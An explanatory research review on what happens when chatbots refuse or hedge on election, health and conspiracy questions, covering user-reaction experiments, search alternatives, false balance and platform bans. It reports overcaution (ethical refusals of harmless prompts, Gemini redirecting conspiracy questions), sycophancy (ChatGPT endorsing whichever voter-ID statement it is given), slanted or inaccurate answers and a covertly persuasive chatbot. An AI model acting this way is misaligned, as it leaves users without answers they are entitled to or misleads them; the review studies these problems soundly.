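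Many of the errors Forum AI found were of that smaller kind, and refusing the whole question because of them would hurt the user more than it helped. Others were serious. For example, Gemini said that Affordable Care Act premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

Almost a quarter of the replies also failed a test of political neutrality. Failures by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. ChatGPT endorsed the statement that voter ID laws "protect democracy" when given that one, and the statement that they "threaten democracy" when given that one instead. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side, so a chatbot can stay neutral on a contested question without refusing to answer it.

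Forum AI's finding that 90% of election answers failed in some way combines factual errors, slant and poor sources, so an accurate answer with one bad citation counts as a failure. The judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, so small differences between products mean little. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

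In their choice of sources, the chatbots look most like the unreliable sites that refusals might push people towards. About 15% of all replies, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. ChatGPT cited the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* on the persecution of the Uighurs. One possible reason, noted in the newsletter Anchor Change, is that several major news organisations block AI companies from collecting their articles, while propaganda outlets welcome it.

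In NPR's test, state-linked sites appeared about as often in chatbot answers and AI summaries as in ordinary search results, so a user who gave up on a chatbot and searched the web would have seen roughly as many. An answer that cites a state outlet can still be accurate.

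## Experiments on how users react to refusals and hedges

When a chatbot refuses a question it would have answered wrongly, it protects the user only if they don't then read the same falsehood elsewhere. That depends first on how people react to the refusal. Most researchers have studied these reactions by asking people how much they liked a reply, which is easier to measure than what they did afterwards.

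### How much users dislike refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter a prompt and pick the better of two AI models' replies or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier to sort the replies by type. An ethical refusal is made on grounds of law, morality or safety, as when a model won't explain how to hack a computer. A technical refusal is made on grounds of the model's own limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. A disclaimer is a reply that mentions one of these problems but still attempts the task.

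| Type of reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost 51% of their comparisons and tied 41%. Ties were common, so even ordinary answers won only 36% of the time. Ethical refusals still did worse than technical refusals after Pasch controlled for the models and the length of their replies.

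Part of that difference may come from what the other model can offer rather than from ethics. A technical refusal is often the best reply available. If neither model can look up today's gold price, a refusal deserves to beat a made-up number. An ethical refusal, however, usually withholds something the other model has just supplied.

Users were a little more forgiving when they could see a good reason to refuse. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful and 7% on the rest. But 70% of ethical refusals followed prompts the tool did not flag, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives.

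Chatbot Arena is a harsh test for a refusal because users usually see it next to an answer, whereas in everyday use they see only one reply. The win rates show that people prefer an answer when one is in front of them, but not how hard they would look for one.

### Why vague answers went down best

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of refusing. They had 480 Americans each rate eight replies on measures such as satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again. Before each reply, participants read a neutral question and an innocent or harmful motive to imagine having for asking it. For example, a request for classic jokes came with the aim of either filling a coffee-table book or offending people.

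| Strategy | What the model does | Ratings compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | – |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without saying that it is leaving anything out | Lower, but by less than half as much as for a direct refusal |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and says why | Much lower, though slightly better than redirection, especially on transparency |
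| Redirection | Declines but offers related information | Much lower |
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaborating | Lowest |

Participants judged a reply mostly by how well it matched their expectations. Partial compliance came closest to an answer because it stayed on the subject, gave them some content and did not state a refusal. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the polite evasions people use to avoid straining a relationship.

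Partial answers that don't say what they leave out are popular with users. They should push fewer people to other sources than open refusals do, but they may also be the most likely to leave people with an incomplete answer. A partial answer that says what it leaves out would avoid this problem, but this experiment did not include one.

The imagined motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Someone collecting jokes for a book and someone hoping to insult people both want the jokes, so it makes sense that both preferred to get them. Zheng and colleagues also could not rule out that participants forgot the motive and judged the reply as themselves. However, participants imagining a harmful motive reacted somewhat more negatively to refusals than those imagining an innocent one, even though refusing them was more justified.

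The questions concerned offensive language, dangerous subjects, false information and privacy. They were not chosen to be politically contested, so users might react differently to a refusal to discuss immigration.

### When a wrong answer is more satisfying than none

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate experiment, compared refusals with false answers, which users may well find if they leave after a refusal. Its 599 American participants each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies were a mix of correct answers, deliberately false ones and, for most participants, either two or four refusals. Some refusals came with an explanation, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

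On average, participants could tell that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals. Whether they got an answer affected their satisfaction more than whether it seemed right. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones.

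An explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 among participants who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

This dissatisfaction did not extend to the chatbot as a whole. After all 18 questions, participants rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and their intention to use it in future. The combined score was about the same whether the chatbot had refused none, two or four of the questions. This is some of the best evidence against a few refusals driving people away, although the typical session lasted only about 17 minutes, and people may not act on the intentions they state.

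People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception, rating the chatbots that refused 0.41 points lower than the one that never did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so the users most likely to leave may be the least able to judge what they find elsewhere. But they may not search much, since Nahar and colleagues note that in earlier research such people tended to consult less information before making up their minds.

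Occasional refusals also did not make the chatbot's other answers seem more trustworthy. Participants rated those answers as equally accurate whether or not the chatbot sometimes refused, even though users could have taken a refusal as a sign of high standards, as a developer might hope.

Nahar and colleagues left out politics and religion, and they worded all their refusals as inability ("I'm unable to answer that question"). Pasch found that users mind technical refusals less than ethical ones, so people might judge a chatbot more harshly if it declined to discuss abortion because the subject was sensitive.

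### Accounts of feeling abandoned

Ratings of single replies can miss what a refusal means to someone who has been talking to a chatbot for months. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (February 2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues reported on refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

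One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him. "I felt like I was losing a friend," he said. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot would not take his side in an online argument. One clinician thought a reply containing only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

Some users also objected to redirects. One mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could do that. The man who felt he was losing a friend eventually decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice more easily than many others.

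One regular user disliked "soft" refusals, in which the chatbot steers the conversation elsewhere without saying so. She preferred blunt ones because "they're easy to identify". Most raters in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had the opposite preference. She may have differed from them because she had seen enough evasions to recognise them.

The survey responses were milder than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the refusals they read about at 3.64 on average, just below the midpoint, and the professionals rated them at 4.07. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the short-term ones. Only 13 of the 32 users had personally received a refusal while seeking support, and people who volunteer for such a study probably have stronger feelings about chatbots than most.

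Feeling abandoned by a chatbot depends on having a relationship with it, which many users don't have. Someone who asks for the date of an election is unlikely to feel abandoned by a refusal. Accounts of abandonment are more relevant to people who talk to the same assistant every day and might take a refusal to discuss their religion or politics personally.

### Reactance or ordinary disappointment

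The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that restrictions can backfire by causing reactance, an unpleasant urge to regain a freedom that seems to be under threat. The strength of this urge depends on how much the person values the freedom and how serious the threat appears, according to a summary in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). If refusals cause reactance, users should want the withheld information more than they did before they asked, and some should go to extra trouble to get it.

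The same summary describes a test developed by the researchers Dillard and Shen, who gave everyone the same kind of facts about a harmful habit but worded the advice either gently or forcefully. If people resist the forceful version more, the wording has caused reactance, because the facts haven't changed.

A similar test of refusals would give two groups the same question and withhold the same answer. One group would read "I can't help with that" and the other "You shouldn't be asking about this". If the second group searched more, that would be good evidence of reactance. None of the studies of refusals described here ran that test, so their evidence on reactance is only suggestive.

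The strongest hint of reactance is the gap between how users reacted to ethical and technical refusals on Chatbot Arena. A refusal threatens the user's freedom more when the model could have answered. But users may also have felt insulted, or noticed that technical refusals were more often correct. The man who felt he was losing a friend also said of ChatGPT, "You're not supposed to limit our conversation." That sounds very much like reactance, but it is one person's memory of one conversation, and he later accepted the limit.

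The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that people can dislike refusals without feeling reactance. Its refusals cited inability, so they restricted nobody, yet participants rated the unexplained ones barely above the lowest possible score. Ordinary disappointment is enough to explain those ratings. Together, these studies show that people dislike refusals, but not that refusals make people more determined to find an answer. The rush to install VPNs after China blocked Instagram looks more like reactance, although those users had lost an app they used every day and may simply have wanted it back.

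### When a chatbot seems to support the other side

A refusal could also make a chatbot look partisan, as happened when Google's AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 election. Users might then distrust its correct answers on other subjects.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which had three replies to change their mind. Before the conversation, a control group read nothing, and a second group read a general caveat that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A fourth group read the same message along with details of the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph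 of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group and by 0.86 points in the fourth group, so the message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The message also slightly reduced trust in chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations).

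The warned participants continued the conversation, and those who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. The general caveat had no measurable effect on persuasion.

ChatGPT did not refuse anything in this experiment, and the researchers told participants about its supposed bias. A user who meets a refusal would have to conclude on their own that the chatbot was biased. The experiment shows what could follow from that conclusion, but not how many users would reach it. Even then, most of the persuasive effect remained after the strongest message. The general caveat's weak effect suggests that a rule against discussing any election would reduce trust less than a refusal that seems to favour one party, but nobody has tested this with actual refusals.

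### Stated uncertainty and what people do with it

Hedges are harder to judge than refusals because some of them are accurate. The same hedge can be right about the origin of Covid-19 but wrong about whether vaccines cause autism. An experiment that measures only whether a hedge lowers trust therefore can't show whether the hedge helped.

Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less confident in a chatbot and less likely to rely on it. This is useful when the answer is unreliable, but it does harm if people discount a sound one.

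Warnings may affect people's trust in a chatbot more than their confidence in their own judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, participants who read about the risks of AI answers trusted the answers less, but they were as confident as other participants in their decisions about whether to rely on them.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether showing people an AI model's uncertainty led them to check its answers. The experiment compared showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole, for the relations within it, or for individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Showing uncertainty for relations made people less likely to click on links or search the web. They said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with it more often. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people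 agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

When an assistant explains its doubts in detail, users may feel less need to check the answer themselves. This weakens the case for using hedges to nudge users toward other sources. If users should consult an election office, the assistant should probably tell them so directly.

### How false balance distorts a consensus

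False balance means giving two sides similar prominence when the evidence strongly favours one. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether people can correct for false balance when they know exactly how many experts are on each side.

In the main test, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

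People who read the comments perceived less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported, even though the table already contained everything needed to judge how far the experts agreed. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments changed little on statements that divided the panel.

In earlier tests using film critics' reviews, participants who read the best and worst reviews of each film, along with a count of all the reviews, were worse at telling widely praised films from mediocre ones. The effect was small in the first two tests, about 0.3 standard deviations, but rose to about 0.6 in the third, when participants had to rate each excerpt first. Quotations from both sides may therefore distort people's impressions more when they read them closely, as someone who has just asked a chatbot a question might.

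Koehler measured what participants thought experts believed, not their own beliefs, and chose subjects on which few of them had strong views. People with strong views, such as committed opponents of vaccines, might react differently. But research by Dixon, Clarke and others, which Koehler reviews, found a similar effect for the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Readers of newspaper articles that presented both sides thought experts were less certain and more divided than did readers of articles that gave only the dominant view.

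Stating the consensus helps, even if it doesn't solve the problem completely. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised how widely experts agree.

These experiments used tables and news articles, but the same problem could easily arise with a chatbot. The hedge "Some parents believe there is a link, and health agencies say there isn't" pairs the two views and leaves out the evidence, so it gives readers even less help than Koehler gave his participants. An assistant can mention that some parents believe in a link, but it should first say that large studies found none.

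### What users did next

There is very little evidence about what people do after a refusal. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, one person switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which was less helpful than she wanted but "could guide me somehow". Two others came to accept the refusal, though one still felt that nobody could help him. The Los Angeles voter whose request Claude at first refused stayed and reworded it. These four cases show that people sometimes switch, stay or give up, but not how often. The one person who switched went to another leading assistant, not to a fringe website.

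The larger studies could not observe whether users ask again after a refusal. Zheng et al. and Nahar et al. used prewritten replies, so participants could not send a follow-up. Pasch removed 7,539 comparisons that involved more than one prompt, partly because users might have been refining their requests. Those discarded conversations could show how often people on Chatbot Arena reworded a question after a refusal and how often that worked.

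Chat logs would not settle the question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but mostly do not show their beliefs or later decisions. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 requests for shopping advice had no relevant later message from the user, and the other 18 did not show whether the person bought anything. Similarly, if a conversation ends with a refusal, the log would look the same whether the user gave up, opened a search engine or went to a forum.

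The experiment on uncertainty displays recorded whether people clicked on links and searched the web, and researchers could use a similar method to study refusals. They could randomly give each participant a refusal, a redirect or an answer, then record which sites participants visit and test what they believe a day later.

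## What people learn from search engines and other chatbots instead

People who look elsewhere after a refusal may well try a search engine or another chatbot. If these sources inform them about as well as an answer would have, the refusal does little more than delay them. Experiments suggest that search engines often inform people that well, at least on familiar political issues. Search engines are riskier for someone checking a new false story.

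### Searching on familiar political issues

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran one of the most direct comparisons of chatbots and internet search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. The survey found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

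That 13% probably overstates how many people used chatbots to decide how to vote, because the question covered any political issue over four weeks. When asked where they had found out about politics, only 9% of respondents chose chatbots, compared with 29% for search engines and 54% for television.

Luettgau and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people in the UK. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after their research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Half the statements were true and half were false. Each person researched two of the four topics, and the other two showed how much the ratings would change without research.

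Research made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones, whichever tool they used. The average gain was 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32) on the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no effect. Chatbot users gained 0.02 more than search users (−0.09 to 0.13). They also finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

This result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a gap of up to 0.05 in either direction would be negligible, but their interval extends well beyond that. The true gap could favour search by as much as a third of the average gain, or chatbots by as much as half of it.

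If the two tools are about equal, a user who searches after a refusal loses little. But the trial required all participants to do some research, and they spent almost 20 minutes on it. Many people would spend less time than that after a refusal, and those who gave up would learn nothing.

Two other experiments found no clear difference between chatbot and search users. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and tested them on crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, and about as much as Google users. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people research a long-running debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms. They predicted that chatbot users would pick up fewer new arguments and reason less well about the issue, but neither difference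 was significant. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People may still learn in more depth from search engines than from chatbots. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite research by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web searches.

### When searching makes people believe a false story

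Participants in those experiments researched broad issues that reliable sources had covered for years. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, gave people the harder task of checking a specific news article. They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. Most of the articles were a day or two old, so the researchers hired professional fact-checkers to rate them instead of waiting for published fact-checks.

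Participants could rate an article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. In two experiments, the researchers compared people they had asked to search online with people they had not. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table shows how searching changed the share who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
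|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same as in 2, but months later | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About Covid-19, up to 72 hours old | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false.

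Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching did not make people worse overall at telling the two apart. In the before-and-after experiments, searching did make people worse at this. The overall effect of searching therefore depends on how often people look up true stories versus false ones.

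The results imply that if a chatbot refuses to answer someone's question about a new false story, that person may be better off giving up than searching.

### Why the wording of a search matters

Aslett and colleagues explain their results by data voids, subjects on which a search engine can find little reliable material. Reputable outlets often ignore false stories, and fact-checkers never get to most of them. Low-quality sites copy the stories from one another and repeat their distinctive phrases. Someone who types one of those phrases into Google finds several pages that seem to confirm the story.

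One article in the fifth experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. An unreliable site appeared in the results for 63% of the searches that used the phrase "engineered famine" and for none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

Participants in that experiment had installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google results. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of people checking a true article. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only highly reliable ones.

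When people pasted in the article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. They might also have been easier to mislead for other reasons, so the results can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the false beliefs.

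In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the search records and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search. Participants who correctly identified a false article had used fewer words from its headline in their queries and had searched slightly more often, an average of 1.8 times compared with 1.5. Later searches also tended to return better sources. The researchers tried to teach people better habits through prompts in the search interface, but these had little effect.

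A user whose question a chatbot has just refused may well paste it into Google. If the question is "Do vaccines cause autism?", the results should be reliable, because health agencies and journalists have used those words for years. The results could be much worse if the question contains a phrase that only people promoting a rumour use.

### Which questions lack reliable results

Few searches lead to a page made up mostly of poor sources. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media and classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids. The 38% in the fifth experiment is much higher partly because Aslett and colleagues counted anyone who saw a single unreliable site, and partly because their participants were checking false stories.

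Google used to show a banner on some results pages warning that the results might not be reliable. Robertson and colleagues saw it on only 0.02% of their searches in October 2023, and it had disappeared by September 2024. Many of the searches that had triggered it still returned low-quality sites. A chatbot that declines a question and suggests Google Search may therefore send the user to poor results with no warning.

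Searching increased belief in false articles even three to six months after publication, and even when the articles were about Covid-19, one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world. The common factor was probably that reliable sources had not addressed the particular claim.

Searching seems to help when reliable sources have addressed the topic. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) asked 961 Americans to judge claims that came mostly from fact-checkers' archives. One group searched on their own, following basic advice on checking sources. Two groups used an AI fact-checker, which guided one group through the evidence and gave the other a verdict with sources. A fourth group read unrelated news. Ten days later, the researchers tested people again on new claims, without any tool.

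| Group | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later | Returned for the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much accuracy users lose when an AI refuses a question it would have answered well. A user who searched instead would be right about 11 percentage points less often than one who got the AI verdict, and a user who gave up would be right about 25 points less often. If half searched and half gave up, the average loss would be about 18 points.

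The second test suggests that people who do their own checking get better at it, which would be a hidden benefit of refusals. But fewer than half of the people who had searched returned for it, and those who did may have been the most capable or motivated. Churina and colleagues also recruited the search group after the other three instead of assigning people to all four groups at random, so its results are less certain.

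### AI answers on the results page

Aslett and colleagues finished their experiments in 2021, before AI summaries appeared above many search results. Someone who leaves a chatbot for a search engine may now read another AI's answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that these summaries can shift people's opinions, although a changed opinion isn't necessarily a mistaken one.

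Google's AI summaries are fairly accurate on simple factual questions. The AI company Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches in a study for the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. They were right 85% of the time in late 2025 and 91% in early 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Oumi used GPT-5 to mark the answers and adjusted the totals for GPT-5's error rate. Oumi did not check whether people would have done better with ordinary search results, and its questions were not about new rumours.

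NPR's test found that, on foreign propaganda, the summaries were less reliable than the ordinary links. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

A shortage of reliable sources affects chatbots too. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Chatbots may therefore be most likely to get wrong the same questions that are riskiest to search. If so, refusing to answer them does less harm. But chatbots can sometimes find sources that a user would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories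 whose only correction was in Turkish, which the AI found and summarised for him.

A redirect can avoid some of the problems with searching if it links to the right page. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, who saw real photographs with false captions. Some participants got only links about the claim, some got a written explanation, some discussed the claim with a fact-checking chatbot, and a control group got no correction.

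Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was the best at telling true claims from false ones, but it beat the control group by only about 0.1 standard deviations. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by similar amounts. A week later, the chatbot group had lost its advantage and declined relative to the control group, while the links group had declined least. Good links may therefore help people assess a specific claim almost as well as a full answer does, but a suggestion to "try Google Search" helps them much less.

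### Chatbots from conservative platforms

Instead of searching, a user could ask another chatbot the same question. Some companies advertise theirs as an alternative to the supposed liberal bias of the leading assistants. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested five mainstream chatbots and two from conservative social media companies on two political quizzes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

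The quizzes asked for opinions on subjects from abortion to globalisation. If a chatbot declined, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version, Sonnet 4. Most of the others chose one after one or two reminders. The chatbots were refusing to give opinions, so these results reveal little about how they would handle a factual question.

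Arya, the chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything. Asked to rate the US parties out of 100, it gave the Republicans 70 and the Democrats 20, while nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined. Arya was also unreliable, giving varying answers to 42.5% of the questions when asked each one three times. It sometimes scrambled the words, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong".

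Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, scored left of centre on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity and apparently differs from it mainly in its choice of sources. It cited the same handful of conservative outlets every time, even when their articles had little to do with the question. A user who wanted a more conservative answer might not get one, and would find it harder to check the answer against a range of sources.

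Grok scored further to the right on one quiz than it had in earlier tests, but its result on the other quiz was still "establishment liberal". Its owner, Elon Musk, had intervened directly in its answers. In July 2025, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day he released a version that gave low birth rates instead.

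A slanted chatbot can still give accurate facts, and Brookings did not test accuracy. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction measurably changed how well people learned to tell true statements from false ones. But GPT-4o is a mainstream model, and the researchers warn that more biased models could have larger effects.

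### What other chatbots said about conspiracy theories

In late 2024, switching chatbots made a large difference to people asking about conspiracy theories. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems between 30 October and 16 December 2024: ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok-2 Mini, and Grok-2 Mini in its "Fun Mode". All of these models are now at least two years old, so the results are evidence about that period, not about today's assistants.

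The researchers asked the questions a casually curious person might ask about nine theories. Five were old, including the claims that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks and that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. Four were linked to recent news, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton.

Gemini was the only system that often did not answer. It gave a stock reply to 36 questions, typically a redirect to Google Search. Judging by the size of the dataset, that was about two in five of the questions it received.

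A user who took the same question to Perplexity would usually have found reliable sources and facts that contradicted the theory. Grok's Fun Mode was much worse. It joked about the theories, often treated them as open questions, and directed people who asked about 9/11 to conspiracy websites. A refusal that led someone to Fun Mode could have done harm, but that person could have found a better answer by switching again to almost any other chatbot in the test.

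The chatbots countered the Hurricane Milton claim about as firmly as older theories, although it was only weeks old. Their replies were weakest on the Kennedy assassination, where they often presented the official finding alongside competing theories. Six decades of books and films about the case had given them plenty of material to draw on, much of it speculative.

Newer chatbots seem to be better at this. In NPR's July 2026 test, all six chatbots, including Grok, corrected the false premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Switching between the leading assistants is therefore less risky today than it was in 2024, though Grok's weak replies to vaccine sceptics in Timoneda's audit show that some risk remains.

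### Whether refusals make people switch

Neither Brookings nor FitzGerald and colleagues measured how many people use these alternatives, or why. No public usage data seem to show whether refusals lead people to switch chatbots. People dislike refusals, but that doesn't show that they switch because of them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is the closest experiment, though it tested covert persuasion rather than refusals. Some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue a position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They rated their chatbot as more biased than other participants rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A refusal could put people off in the same way if it makes a chatbot look biased. But this chatbot pushed an opinion on people who had not asked for one,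 and participants may not have acted as they said they would.

The same paper gives a reason to expect that few people will choose an assistant for its politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and under 6% were about politics, policy and social issues combined. Most people would rarely meet a political refusal, and someone who did could ask a second chatbot that one question and keep using the first for everything else. The number of people using each chatbot wouldn't show that kind of switching, which would appear only in records that follow the same person from one service to another, like those Nielsen collected on Parler's users.

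## What platform bans can and cannot show about refusals

No public records show what people read after an AI refuses to answer their question, so platform bans and blocks are the closest available comparison. These cases differ from refusals, and almost as much from one another.

| Case | What people lost | Who lost it | Closest substitutes | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
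| r/The_Donald and r/Incels | A forum | Its members | Very close: websites run by the same communities | Posts, users and toxicity | Posts fell by more than half; r/The_Donald's users became more toxic |
| Twitter suspensions | About 70,000 accounts | Their followers | Close: the rest of Twitter | Links to misinformation sites | Followers shared fewer |
| Parler shutdown | A whole site, for more than a month | Its users | Very close: several sites with equally loose rules | Visits to sites and apps | No significant change in fringe visits overall |
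| Banned influencers | One person's account | That person's audience | Mixed: often a smaller channel elsewhere | Google searches and Wikipedia views | Down 63% and 43% after a year |
| Hate organisations on Facebook | The leaders' accounts | Their audience | Unclear | Hateful posts seen and written | People saw about 10% fewer; core followers briefly posted more |
| Facebook's vaccine rules | Posts making listed claims | All Facebook users | Very close: surviving posts, other groups, Twitter | Posts, engagement and links | Fewer posts, no clear fall in engagement |
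| News in Canada | Professional news | Facebook and Instagram users | Very close: the outlets' own websites | Engagement and survey answers | Most did not notice; about 18% of those surveyed said they had started visiting news sites |
| Instagram in China | An app they used daily | Users on the mainland | The same app, through a VPN | App rankings and use of other blocked sites | Many got round the block |
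| Google's election refusals | One answer | Anyone who asked | Very close: web search and official websites | Whether the chatbot answered | Unknown |

Parler's users and Canadian Facebook users both had good, easily available replacements, but only Parler's users switched in large enough numbers to keep their overall habits much the same. Like Parler's users, chatbot users are deliberately looking for something, but Parler is otherwise a poor guide to their behavior.

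### When giving up is the good outcome

Bans usually remove a source that is less reliable than what remains. If a follower of Alex Jones loses track of him and reads nothing in his place, that person sees fewer false claims, and the ban has worked. A refusal may instead withhold the most reliable answer the user was going to get. If someone asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, gets no answer and drops the subject, the refusal has left that person worse informed than an accurate answer would have, even though they never visited a fringe website.

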